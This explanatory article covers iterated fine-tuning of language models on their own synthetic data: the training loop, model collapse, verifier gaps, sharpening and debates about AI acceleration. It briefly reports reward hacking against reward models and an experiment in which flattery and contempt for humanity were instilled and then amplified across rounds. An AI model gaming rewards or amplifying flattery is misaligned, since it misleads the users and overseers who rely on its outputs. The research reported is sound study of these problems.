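# Iterated fine-tuning on synthetic data, out-of-distribution generalisation and the pace of AI progress

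## What is iterated fine-tuning on synthetic data, and why might it be slow?

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, that developers train to continue text. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a chosen, usually smaller, set of data. Synthetic data is training data that a model produced, whereas older practice relied on data that people wrote or recorded. In iterated fine-tuning on synthetic data, a model produces many answers to a set of problems, a judge of some kind picks out the good ones, developers fine-tune the model on those, and the improved model produces the next batch.

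Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, give two reasons why developers work this way. Expert-written data is expensive and hard to gather in bulk, and human feedback carries less information once a model does a task about as well as the people who grade it. Developers already use synthetic data on a large scale. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model for Korean and English, puts synthetic data at about 80 per cent of the 1.15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the middle stage of the model's training, though the report's own breakdown by category implies rather less. Researchers disagree about how far and how fast this loop can advance AI.

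### How developers train a language model

Training starts with pretraining, which produces a base model. Developers feed the network an enormous body of text and adjust the weights so that it gives a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

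Most companies keep the details private, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published everything about a smaller model. They pretrained it on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained it on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. For the larger version, these stages and a short one on long documents took about 47 days, while all the later training took about nine.

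A base model continues text, which may not produce a good answer to a question. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and use the same next-token training to teach the model to imitate those answers. Reinforcement learning doesn't need answers to imitate. The model makes an attempt, a scoring rule gives it a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward may come from people's preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or from an automatic check of whether the output is correct (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards).

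The Chinese company DeepSeek set out the second kind in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A rule compared the final result with the known one, or ran the model's code against test cases. Each answer *i* then received an "advantage", which determines how strongly training pushes its probability up or down:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

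Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25, and each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Over 10,400 training steps of 512 answers each, the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

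What a model learns depends on its training distribution, meaning the range of examples it is trained on and how often each kind occurs. Suppose a model has been trained to add numbers of up to five digits. Adding two three-digit numbers is an in-distribution task, even if that exact pair never appeared in training. Adding two ten-digit numbers is out of distribution because the numbers are longer than any in training, though the method is the same. Out-of-distribution generalisation is doing well on tasks that differ in kind or difficulty from those in training. The distinction is a matter of degree, and researchers usually draw the line by choosing two test sets. Anthropic, for instance, trained models to judge chat replies, then tested them on unseen examples from the same collections and on examples from two other collections.

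### The loop in five steps

Published versions of the loop differ in detail but have the same basic form. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) is a clear example, using Google's PaLM 2 models and 7,500 competition mathematics problems.

1. Choose prompts. Here they were the 7,500 problems, which people had written.
2. Generate. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem.
3. Judge. A program compared each final answer with the known one and discarded the solutions that missed. The researchers kept at most ten solutions per problem, so that easy problems would not swamp hard ones.
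4. Train. They fine-tuned the model on the surviving solutions.
5. Repeat, with the improved model writing the next batch.

The training step maximises the average of r(x, y) log p(y | x), where x is a problem, y a solution, p(y | x) the probability the model gives that solution, and r the judge's verdict. When r is 1 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, the wrong solutions add nothing to the average, so the step is ordinary fine-tuning on the right ones. Singh and colleagues started each round of training from the base model, because a model fine-tuned repeatedly transferred less well to related tasks. Reinforcement learning like DeepSeek's runs the same loop in much smaller steps, updating the model after each batch of answers instead of after a pass through the whole problem set.

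Training on the model's own filtered solutions worked better than training on human-written ones, even when the researchers allowed only one solution per problem in each set. The larger model scored 41 per cent on the mathematics test after two rounds and 41.9 per cent after three. On a smaller set of programming problems, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second made the model worse, probably because it overfitted to so few problems. Singh and colleagues also note that the method needs a set of problems, which people have to collect for each new task, and a way of scoring the answers.

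The scoring step matters most in this loop. A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules. It takes little compute, so it can run millions of times, and it almost never accepts a wrong proof, but it works only on problems that somebody has stated in a formal language. Other automatic checks let more errors through. A program that compares final answers will pass a solution that reached the right number by bad reasoning, and on a multiple-choice question with five options it will pass an average of one blind guess in five.

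Human judges can assess work that a proof checker can't, such as an essay or a piece of advice, but they are slow and expensive. Developers therefore usually collect a sample of human judgements, train a second model to predict them, and use this "reward model" to score everything else. DeepSeek found that large-scale training against reward models led to reward hacking, in which outputs score well without being good. It therefore kept reward models out of its reasoning training and used preference rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a related reason for preferring programmatic checks, which is that noise in a reward model could drown out the training signal.

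The model can also judge its own answers. This requires only computation and works on any task, but the model may well repeat the mistakes it made in writing an answer when it judges that answer. One early method took a majority vote among the model's own answers and treated the winner as correct. In a closed loop, every answer, label and reward comes from the model being trained. (Yang and colleagues use the phrase more loosely, for any automated cycle, including those with outside checkers.) A "verifier" is whatever does the judging, whether a program, a person or a model.

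Some tasks are too hard for any of these judges to assess reliably. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of task: those with an algorithmic training signal, such as winning a game; those with a human training signal, such as driving well; and those "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system. For the third kind, a person cannot demonstrate the right answer, or reliably recognise it except perhaps by waiting years for the results.

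### From board games to reasoning models

The loop is older than its use on language models. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration on the board game Hex. A slow search program, the expert, explored many continuations from each position, and a fast neural network, the apprentice, learned to predict the expert's choices. The researchers then used the apprentice to guide the search, which made the expert stronger, and trained a new apprentice on the stronger expert's choices. A guided search won 97 per cent of games against an unguided one, whereas an unguided search of twice the length won only 56 per cent.

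They also identified the two factors that set the speed of such a loop. The first is how much better the expert is than the apprentice, which limits how much the apprentice can learn in each round. The second is how much of that gap the apprentice closes in training. Both also apply to language models, where generating many answers and discarding the bad ones serves as the expert.

AlphaZero made the idea famous. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave the program only the rules of each game, which also determined the score of each finished game, and it began by playing at random. At chess it overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest engines, after four hours of training, with 5,000 chips generating games and 64 training the network. The same learning method worked for chess, shogi and Go, but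 the researchers trained a separate network for each game.

Christiano and colleagues proposed a training method for tasks that, unlike games, have no perfect way to judge the result. It became known as iterated distillation and amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, several copies of the model answer those, and the person combines their answers (amplification). The developers then train a single model to give the combined answer directly (distillation), and copies of this better model help with harder questions in the next round. The method worked on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. A hand-written program did the splitting in these tests, so the results don't show whether people can split up real work in the same way.

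In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the loop to language models that reason in words. They had GPT-J write out its reasoning before each answer, then fine-tuned it on the reasoning that ended in correct answers. At the start, the model got fewer than 1 per cent of two-digit additions right. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5 per cent of one- to five-digit additions right. During training, it was generally poor at additions of a given length until it was good at those one digit shorter.

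Without help, the process stops once the model solves no new problems, because failed attempts provide nothing to train on. To address this, the researchers gave the model the correct answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that led to that answer, and then trained it on the reasoning without the hint. This sped up learning, and the model improved on sums of several lengths at once. When they later added longer sums to the training, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, although it had not trained on sums of those lengths. The process also depends on the starting model, and it never got going with GPT-2, an older and weaker model, even on arithmetic.

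Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) followed in 2023, and the experiment of Singh and colleagues is a simplified form of it. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, came next, with OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls DeepSeek's account the clearest public recipe. DeepSeek first trained a model by reinforcement learning alone, then used filtered samples of its reasoning to start off a second model. After a long run of reinforcement learning on the second model, DeepSeek filtered the outputs again into about 800,000 examples, fine-tuned on them, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. This process includes all the steps of STaR, but at a much larger scale and with the loop repeated several times to make one product.

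### Quantity, quality and coverage

People who say that AI is "running out of data" may mean different things. The research group Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. More quantity means more of what the developer already has, such as more programming exercises at the same level of difficulty. Higher quality means better demonstrations of the same skills, such as an expert's step-by-step solution to a hard problem where the existing data has mediocre ones. Wider coverage means adding knowledge or skills that the data lacks altogether. For example, a collection of finished financial spreadsheets may contain no record of how an analyst builds one.

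The loop relieves some of these shortages more than others. A model can write an almost unlimited number of exercises like the old ones. It can also raise quality where a judge reliably separates good answers from bad, since filtering out the bad ones lifts the average. Coverage is harder to improve. If a model's training contains nothing relevant to how a particular factory machine behaves, no amount of sampling will reveal it, and somebody has to record the work, build a simulation or let the model practise. Out-of-distribution generalisation could reduce this extra work, because a model that copes with tasks a little beyond its data needs fewer new recordings.

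### Stall, slow grind or acceleration

There are broadly three views of where the loop leads. (The *International AI Safety Report* describes a similar range for AI as a whole, with scenarios to 2030 that run from stagnation to faster improvement.) One way to state the three views is to treat progress as a series of equal gains, where the first takes time T₁, the second T₂ and so on. We can't test the views this way, because there is no agreed measure of whether two gains are equal.

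If the loop stalls, each gain takes longer than the last, until one never arrives. Extra rounds take as many resources as before but improve the model less and less, and only something from outside the loop, such as new problems or a better judge, can restart progress. The worst case would be model collapse, in which models lose variety and accuracy when developers train generation after generation on unselected model output.

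In a slow grind, progress continues, but each gain requires new data or effort and does not speed up the next. T₂ is then about as long as T₁, or longer, unless the developer spends more. These gains require scarce people as well as computation. The news outlet Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Peter McIntyre, whose company builds RL environments (tasks with a scoring rule in which a model can act and learn) for AI developers. Expert attackers must design the environments that teach a model to resist malicious instructions, and there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire."

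Acceleration means that each gain shortens the wait for the next. The improved model might write better training data, or do some of the research that produces its successor. The strongest version is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at a quickening pace with little growth in computing hardware. A data shortage need not rule this out. Forethought writes, "Every step might take 50% longer, but progress still accelerates." If the steps would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and so on, halving each time, they now take 18, 9 and 4.5. The whole series takes 36 months instead of 24, but each step is still half as long as the one before. To prevent acceleration, the obstacle would have to grow from step to step.

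We can't tell which view is right from the dates of the gains alone. Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has climbed to billions of dollars a year, and a slow, laborious process with a fast-growing budget can look much like acceleration on a chart of test scores against time. To tell the two apart, we also need to know how many problems, how many expert hours and how much computation each gain required, and whether the next gain required less.

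## Does a model get worse when trained on its own output?

If developers skip the judging step and train each model on whatever the previous one wrote, they risk model collapse. How bad the collapse gets depends largely on whether they keep the original data.

### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

The simplest case doesn't involve a neural network. Suppose people's heights follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, which is defined by its mean and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean). We measure n people and fit a normal distribution to their heights, using the sample's mean and variance. We then draw n imaginary heights from the fitted curve, discard the real ones, fit a new curve to the imaginary heights, and repeat.

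A sample's variance is on average slightly smaller than that of the distribution it came from, because we measure distances from the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the sample's points than the true mean does. The ratio is (n − 1)/n, so after k generations

expected variance = original variance × ((n − 1)/n)^k

With n = 100, each generation loses 1 per cent of the variance, and about 37 per cent is left after 100 generations. With n = 10,000, the same loss takes about 10,000 generations.

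Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when computing the variance removes this bias, so the expected variance stays constant. However, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1, over a number of generations roughly proportional to n. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and repeated multiplication of this kind usually shrinks a number. For example, a variance that falls by half and then rises by half ends at 75 per cent of its starting value. The average over many runs stays constant only because the variance grows very large in a few of them. Without the correction, the bias adds to this shrinkage, and a typical run with n = 100 has about 13 per cent of its variance left after 100 generations, compared with an average of 37 per cent.

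Rare cases disappear first. If the variance falls to 37 per cent of its original value and the mean stays the same, the share of heights more than three original standard deviations from the mean falls from about one in 370 to less than one in a million. The share within one original standard deviation rises from 68 to 90 per cent.

The same thing happens with words. Suppose a word occurs once in a text of n words, and the model learns exactly that frequency. A new text of n words sampled from the model will lack the word about 37 per cent of the time. For a word that occurred ten times, the chance is about one in 22,000. Once a word is missing, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so it never comes back. After ten generations, a word that occurred once has about a 16 per cent chance of surviving, while one that occurred 100 times is almost certain to survive. Language models don't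 give any token a probability of exactly zero, but they can give a token such a low probability that it never appears in practice.

### The experiment in *Nature*

The best-known test on a language model is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block, and fine-tuned the next model on the continuations.

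Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. On real articles, it rose from about 20 to 28 when none of the original text was kept. Mixing a random 10 per cent of that text back in at every generation kept the damage minor. In one example from the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

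The paper warned that indiscriminate use of model output causes "irreversible defects", and the press repeated the warning. But the experiment was harsher than the bell curve example in one respect, because the researchers generated text with beam search. This method looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random, so it removes unusual text even before any sampling error does. The decline may also be limited. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that in an earlier version of the experiment perplexity rose, fell back and then levelled off at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's.

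### Replacing the data or adding to it

In the harsher of these two settings, as in the bell-curve example, each generation's data replaces the previous generation's. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with letting the data accumulate, so that each new model trains on the original data plus everything the earlier models wrote.

They trained small language models from scratch, with 9 million to 125 million weights, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each trained model then wrote a new collection of the same size. When each new collection replaced the previous one as training data, error on held-out stories rose from generation to generation. When the collections accumulated, error stayed level or fell, perhaps partly because the later models had more data and so trained for more steps. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had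 written TinyStories, so the fixed body of good text that protected the models was itself synthetic.

The researchers also worked out the mathematics for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. Each model labels the same T inputs, with some random noise added, and the next model learns from those labels. Let σ² be the variance of the noise and d the number of inputs to the sum. The first model's expected error is then

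c = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

If the labels replace one another, the error after n generations is c × n. Each model inherits all the earlier mistakes and adds a new one of the same size. If the labels accumulate, the error is

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which is always below c × π²/6, or about 1.64c

The terms shrink because the newest batch makes up only 1/n of the data by generation n. Its noise moves the fitted weights by 1/n as much, and squaring gives 1/n². The researchers also considered a middle case, in which the old data is discarded but the new synthetic batch is as large as the accumulated data would have been. The terms are then 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows slowly but without limit. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

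| What generation n trains on | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newest synthetic batch | 10 | 100 | none |
| A synthetic batch n times as large | 2.9 | 5.2 | none |
| The original data and all synthetic batches | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

A model can still lose detail when its error has a limit. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested the accumulating design on a model that generates pictures of faces, the error kept rising slowly, and the model no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. *Strong model collapse*, a 2024 paper by Elvis Dohmatob and others, reports a much more severe effect. According to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grows.

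Much of this disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. An error of 1.64c is collapse to researchers who count any lasting shortfall compared with training on real data alone, but not to those who count only an error that grows without limit. Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation study, and his colleagues expect that future models will lose some rare material but will not fail catastrophically. They can't say how much will be lost, or how quickly.

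Developers also often train small models on the output of larger ones. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on one another's output. A model collapses if it receives data, even indirectly, from a model with no stable source. But a model trained only on synthetic data can remain stable if the model supplying the data draws only on stable sources.

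### Do a model's habits grow stronger?

Another worry, besides loss of variety, is that training a model on its own flattering answers might make the next model flatter users more. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (May 2026). An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They first fine-tuned models on a small set of examples to give each one of seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity. Each model then generated the training data for the next.

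The researchers used three training methods. In the first two, the next model learned to imitate either chat answers or free-standing documents, and each round started again from the initial model. The trait usually faded or held steady. Of 270 runs with documents, only 12 showed amplification, which they defined as a rise of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in the fourth round or later. When the trait grew with chat answers, small changes to the setup could stop it. In one setting, superstitious optimism grew when they used 24 examples to create the trait, but faded almost to nothing when they used 26. Where it grew, the answers could degenerate into strings of lucky emojis.

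The third method was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. Traits grew stronger across a wide range of settings when each round continued from the previous model's weights, often while the answers remained coherent. This growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the initial model.

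The difference probably arises because imitation gives the next model a target, which it copies imperfectly, while preference training pushes the model away from its starting point. If the weights carry over between rounds, each push adds to the last. However, Roe and colleagues measured traits, not skill. They scored answers to 12 questions per trait for the trait itself and for coherence, and didn't give the models harder problems to solve. We therefore can't tell from their result whether a loop that rewards correct answers will stall.

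### Gains that flatten

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) did measure skill. The researchers started with five small open models and human-written problems in mathematics and science. In each round of their method, KITE, the model wrote 2,000 new questions aimed at the skills it was worst at, then answered each question ten times. The researchers kept 500 questions on which its plausible answers disagreed moderately. An outside model, gpt-5-mini, supplied or checked the answers. The researchers then added the new questions to all the earlier data and restarted training from the initial model.

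After five rounds, average scores on four tests had risen by 1.8 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Training on the human-written problems alone raised them by 0.8 to 1.2 points. Two simpler methods, in which the model wrote more problems from examples, raised them by only 0.1 to 0.5 points, even though they used the same human-written problems and the same outside model for the answers. Adding synthetic problems gave smaller gains than adding none, unless the problems were carefully chosen.

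Luo and colleagues ran one model for nine rounds. Its scores rose on every test, but by less and less, although each round added the same number of labelled questions. This looks like the start of a stall. The tests still had room to show further gains, since after five rounds the model was getting more than half the questions wrong on three of the four. But the experiment covers only one small model and one recipe, and the model wasn't trained purely on its own output, because gpt-5-mini handled the answers. The researchers acknowledge that some of the gain may have come from gpt-5-mini's knowledge.

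They also repeated the Wikipedia test with Llama-3-8B, which has 64 times as many weights as OPT-125m. Unselected output still made perplexity worse in each of five rounds, so the problem also occurs in a larger, newer model. But this test used fine-tuning. The experiments here that trained language models from scratch used at most 125 million weights, so they are weak evidence about what would happen to a frontier model.

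### Ordinary training pipelines

Unlike the starkest collapse experiments, developers usually keep their old data and add to it. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Meta trained its first three generations of Llama models on 1.4, 2 and 15 trillion tokens. Developers also filter what they collect. Yang and colleagues describe FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages chosen by a classifier trained on a language model's ratings of educational value. In the loop described earlier, Singh and colleagues restarted each round from the base model. A high share of synthetic data, such as the 80 per cent reported for the middle stage of Solar Open's training, is therefore not in itself a sign that a model will collapse.

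The loss of rare material is a more realistic danger, and average scores can hide it. In one test by Luo and colleagues, ordinary synthetic training made a model better at data and money problems, where it was already strong, and worse at algebra and scheduling. Filtering may add to the loss. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, prove that selection can speed up collapse when the selector compares candidates with a narrow, unrepresentative sample of real data, because it discards good examples of whatever the sample lacks. Developers have to test rare skills separately to detect the loss.

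Avoiding collapse does not by itself make models better. In the regression example, later models never beat the first, even when each new batch is added to the earlier data, because each batch contains only what the first model had already learned, plus noise. For a later model to improve, it needs information that unselected output lacks, such as a verifier's judgement of which answers are right.

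## Where does improvement come from if the model writes its own training data?

A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, seems to rule out this kind of improvement. Let W be some fact about the world, X the data that people have collected about it, and Y anything a computer produces from X. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose W is the boiling point of a new compound and X is a set of laboratory notes that give no clue to it. A model trained on the notes can write a million pages about the compound, but they will be no better a guide to its boiling point than the notes were. As *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out, even the random choices in a model's sampling come from a deterministic program, so they bring in nothing from outside either.

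Yet models do improve when trained on data they wrote. Part of the explanation is that the theorem ignores how much computation is needed. The printed numbers in a sudoku determine its solution, so by the theorem's measure the solution adds no information, but somebody still has to work it out. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* describes a deterministic function whose output contains much more information than its input, as measured for an observer with limited computing time. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), which is sceptical about self-improvement, accepts that more computation can make existing information more accessible, but adds that it can never extract more than the inputs contain.

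The judge can also add information. When a program compares the model's answer with one that a person supplied, the verdict may contain information that was not in the model's training data. We can measure this information in bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If the model is right a quarter of the time, each verdict provides 0.81 bits on average. If it is right once in a hundred attempts, the average is only 0.08 bits, and if it is never right, the verdicts provide no information.

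A proof checker is different, because its verdict follows entirely from the statement and the proof. It does a calculation that the model can't do reliably, but it adds no facts about the world. Mathematics suits the loop so well partly because the answer to a mathematical problem follows from the problem itself, whereas somebody has to measure a fact like a boiling point.

### When judging is easier than producing

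Without known answers or a checking program, the model has to judge its own work. This helps only if it can pick out its good answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this ability by the generation-verification gap. When the judge simply accepts or rejects each answer, the gap is

accuracy of the accepted answers − accuracy of all the answers

Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a problem and 40 are right. The model then judges its own answers, accepting 30 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. Of the 45 accepted answers, 67 per cent are right, compared with 40 per cent of the original 100, so the gap is 27 percentage points. If the model had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero. Fine-tuning on the accepted answers raises accuracy by roughly the gap, less whatever is lost in training. The gap and the share of it kept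 in training correspond to the two factors that Anthony and colleagues identified in their Hex program.

The reasons for a gap depend on the task. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes computational, factual and aesthetic gaps. Solving a large sudoku takes much more computation than checking a finished one. A person may recognise a name without being able to recall it, or recognise great prose without being able to write it.

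Song and colleagues found that a model may gain little from filtering its own answers, even when they are easy to check. They gave four-by-four sudokus to models from Alibaba's Qwen-2 family. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, solved 8.8 per cent, and filtering its answers added 17 points. Models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained almost nothing, because they couldn't reliably check a finished grid. On trivia questions, filtering added less than one point at every size, although the largest model answered 41 per cent correctly.

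The gap also shrinks as the loop repeats. When Song and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion weights. In separate tests, a stronger judge widened the gap, while a stronger writer narrowed it because its remaining mistakes were harder to spot. The judge therefore has to improve at least as fast as the writer to keep the gap from closing.

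Davidson and colleagues did find a gap between recognising facts and producing them. They taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and the models could recognise the right answers before they could produce them. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the answers collapsed, while the ability to recognise them declined more slowly. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 similarly recognised some real share prices and basketball scores that they could not state.

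This doesn't necessarily contradict the trivia result. Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers, one correct and one corrupted. In a self-training loop, the model must write the correct answer before it can approve it, and its wrong answers are likely to be ones it finds plausible. Self-judging also works less well when facts change. After the researchers trained models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

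### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, describe what self-judging can achieve. Sharpening, in their terms, is any process that moves a model's probability towards the responses it scores most highly itself. A perfectly sharpened model would answer each prompt x with the response y that maximises

r_self(y | x)

where r_self is a score computed from the original model alone. The simplest choice is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole response. Computing this for a given response is easy. Finding the most probable response can be extremely hard, since the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. Training on high-scoring samples does some of that search in advance and stores the result in the weights.

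A small example shows the power and limits of sharpening. One standard form of reinforcement learning rewards a high score but penalises movement away from the current model. With the logarithmic score and a penalty of a certain strength, each round of training ideally squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives three possible responses probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The first response's probability rises to 66 per cent after one round, 87 per cent after two and 98 per cent after three.

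If the first response is correct, the model has gone from being right half the time to almost always, with no outside information. If the correct response is the one that started at 30 per cent, its probability falls to 24, then 11, then less than 2 per cent. In both cases, a fourth round would gain almost nothing.

Sharpening therefore works only where a model tends to be more confident in correct answers. To test this, Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses to each question and kept the most probable one. Across seven models and six tasks, this often did better than the usual shortcut of choosing the most likely token at each step. Fine-tuning on the selected responses then built some of this improvement into the model. Huang and colleagues also proved that this kind of fine-tuning needs "coverage", meaning that good responses must already be probable enough under the original model to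 turn up in sampling. In theory, reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can succeed without coverage.

The opposite case, in which the model is confidently wrong, also occurs in practice. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, uses the term "self-confirming loop" for cases where rewards based on a model's confidence strengthen its confident mistakes. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes training runs in which a model improved at a task and then got worse at it. It also cites a case in which models trained for too long on their own majority votes learned to ignore the question and give a stock answer.

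### What a reliable judge can guarantee

A judge that never errs removes the danger of confident mistakes, but the loop can still level off. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, explain why. In their model of the loop, every round draws on the same source of questions and trains only on correct answers. Let α(q) be the model's chance of answering question q correctly. With unlimited samples, fine-tuning would reproduce the distribution of accepted answers exactly:

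p_new(a | q) = p_old(a | q) / α(q) if answer a is right, and 0 if it is wrong

Suppose the model answers a question correctly 20 per cent of the time, using two correct solutions with a probability of 10 per cent each. Keeping only the correct solutions divides each probability by 0.2, which raises it to 50 per cent. One round would make the model perfect on every question it had any chance of answering. Real models don't improve like this because developers have a limited number of samples. Liu and colleagues work out the effect of that limit in three steps.

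1. The developer asks n questions, and the model's average accuracy is x. About nx answers pass. With high probability at least n(x − b) do, where b is an allowance for bad luck that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
2. Fitting a model to N accepted answers leaves an error of at most √(2 log(M/δ) / N). Here M is the number of different models that training could produce, and δ is the chance that the bound fails.
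3. The accepted answers come disproportionately from questions that the model already finds easy. Liu and colleagues assume that, for all but a fraction g of questions, the chance of success is at least c times the average. The error on these questions is then at most 1/c times as large, and the bound counts the remaining fraction g as lost.

Substituting n(x − b) for N gives a floor under the next model's accuracy, which holds with high probability:

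F(x) = 1 − g − A / √(x − b), where A = √(2 log(M/δ)) / (c√n)

The current accuracy x appears under the square root because a better model gets more answers accepted, which gives the next model more training data and a smaller error. This feedback loop weakens as x approaches 1, since at most n answers can pass.

This example uses illustrative, not measured, values of g = 0.02, A = 0.2 and b = 0.01. From an accuracy of 0.10, the floor after one round is 0.98 − 0.2/√0.09, or about 0.31. The second column of the table shows the results of applying the formula repeatedly.

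| Round | Start at 0.10 | Start at 0.05 | Start at 0.05, four times as many questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | no useful guarantee | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.62 | – | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.72 | – | 0.87 |
| Eventual level | 0.75 | – | 0.87 |

Starting from 0.05, the formula gives 0.98 − 0.2/√0.04 = −0.02, which guarantees nothing. The dividing line is at about 0.057. Quadrupling the questions per round halves both A and b, which lowers the dividing line to about 0.016 and raises the eventual level to 0.87. The final shortfall from 0.98 falls from 0.23 to 0.11. In this example, halving the shortfall takes about four times as many questions per round, so improvement is slow.

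F is a lower bound, not a prediction of accuracy. A model that starts at 0.05 may still improve, as may one that has reached 0.75. Developers can't easily calculate the bound for a real model because M and c are unknown.

Experiments by Liu and colleagues show the same general pattern. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen3-32B improved from 38.6 to 43.8 per cent, with gains of 2.9, 1.6 and 0.7 points in successive rounds. The smaller Qwen3-8B rose from 27.5 to 30.7 per cent with 2,400 questions per round, but fell to 23.5 per cent with 600. Starting accuracy also mattered. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, started at 3.0 per cent on GSM8K and ended at 2.7. On an easier set of problems, Qwen3-32B fell from 97.9 to 96.7 per cent, while Llama-3.2-3B rose from 37 to 54.4.

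### Taking away the answer key

The verifier in these experiments knew the right answers. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the benefit remains in a closed loop, where the model has only the questions. It uses Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out which from their statements. Puzzles with more people are harder.

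Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with about 4 billion weights, wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. The researchers labelled an answer right or wrong if at least 60 per cent of the verdicts agreed, and discarded the rest. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation on pairs of answers, one labelled right and the other wrong. Most of the training used puzzles with two or three people, but the curriculum, which ordered training from easy to hard, added a second stage with four or five. The tests used puzzles with two to eight people.

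| Training of Gemma 3 4B | All test puzzles (% correct) | Six to eight people (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 10.3 |
| One closed-loop round | 40.7 | 17.5 |
| Three closed-loop rounds | 44.1 | 19.7 |
| Closed-loop curriculum | 44.8 | 20.6 |
| One round with true labels | 46.6 | 21.4 |
| Curriculum with true labels | 53.3 | 28.2 |
| Curriculum with the model's own labels first, then true labels | 53.3 | 29.8 |

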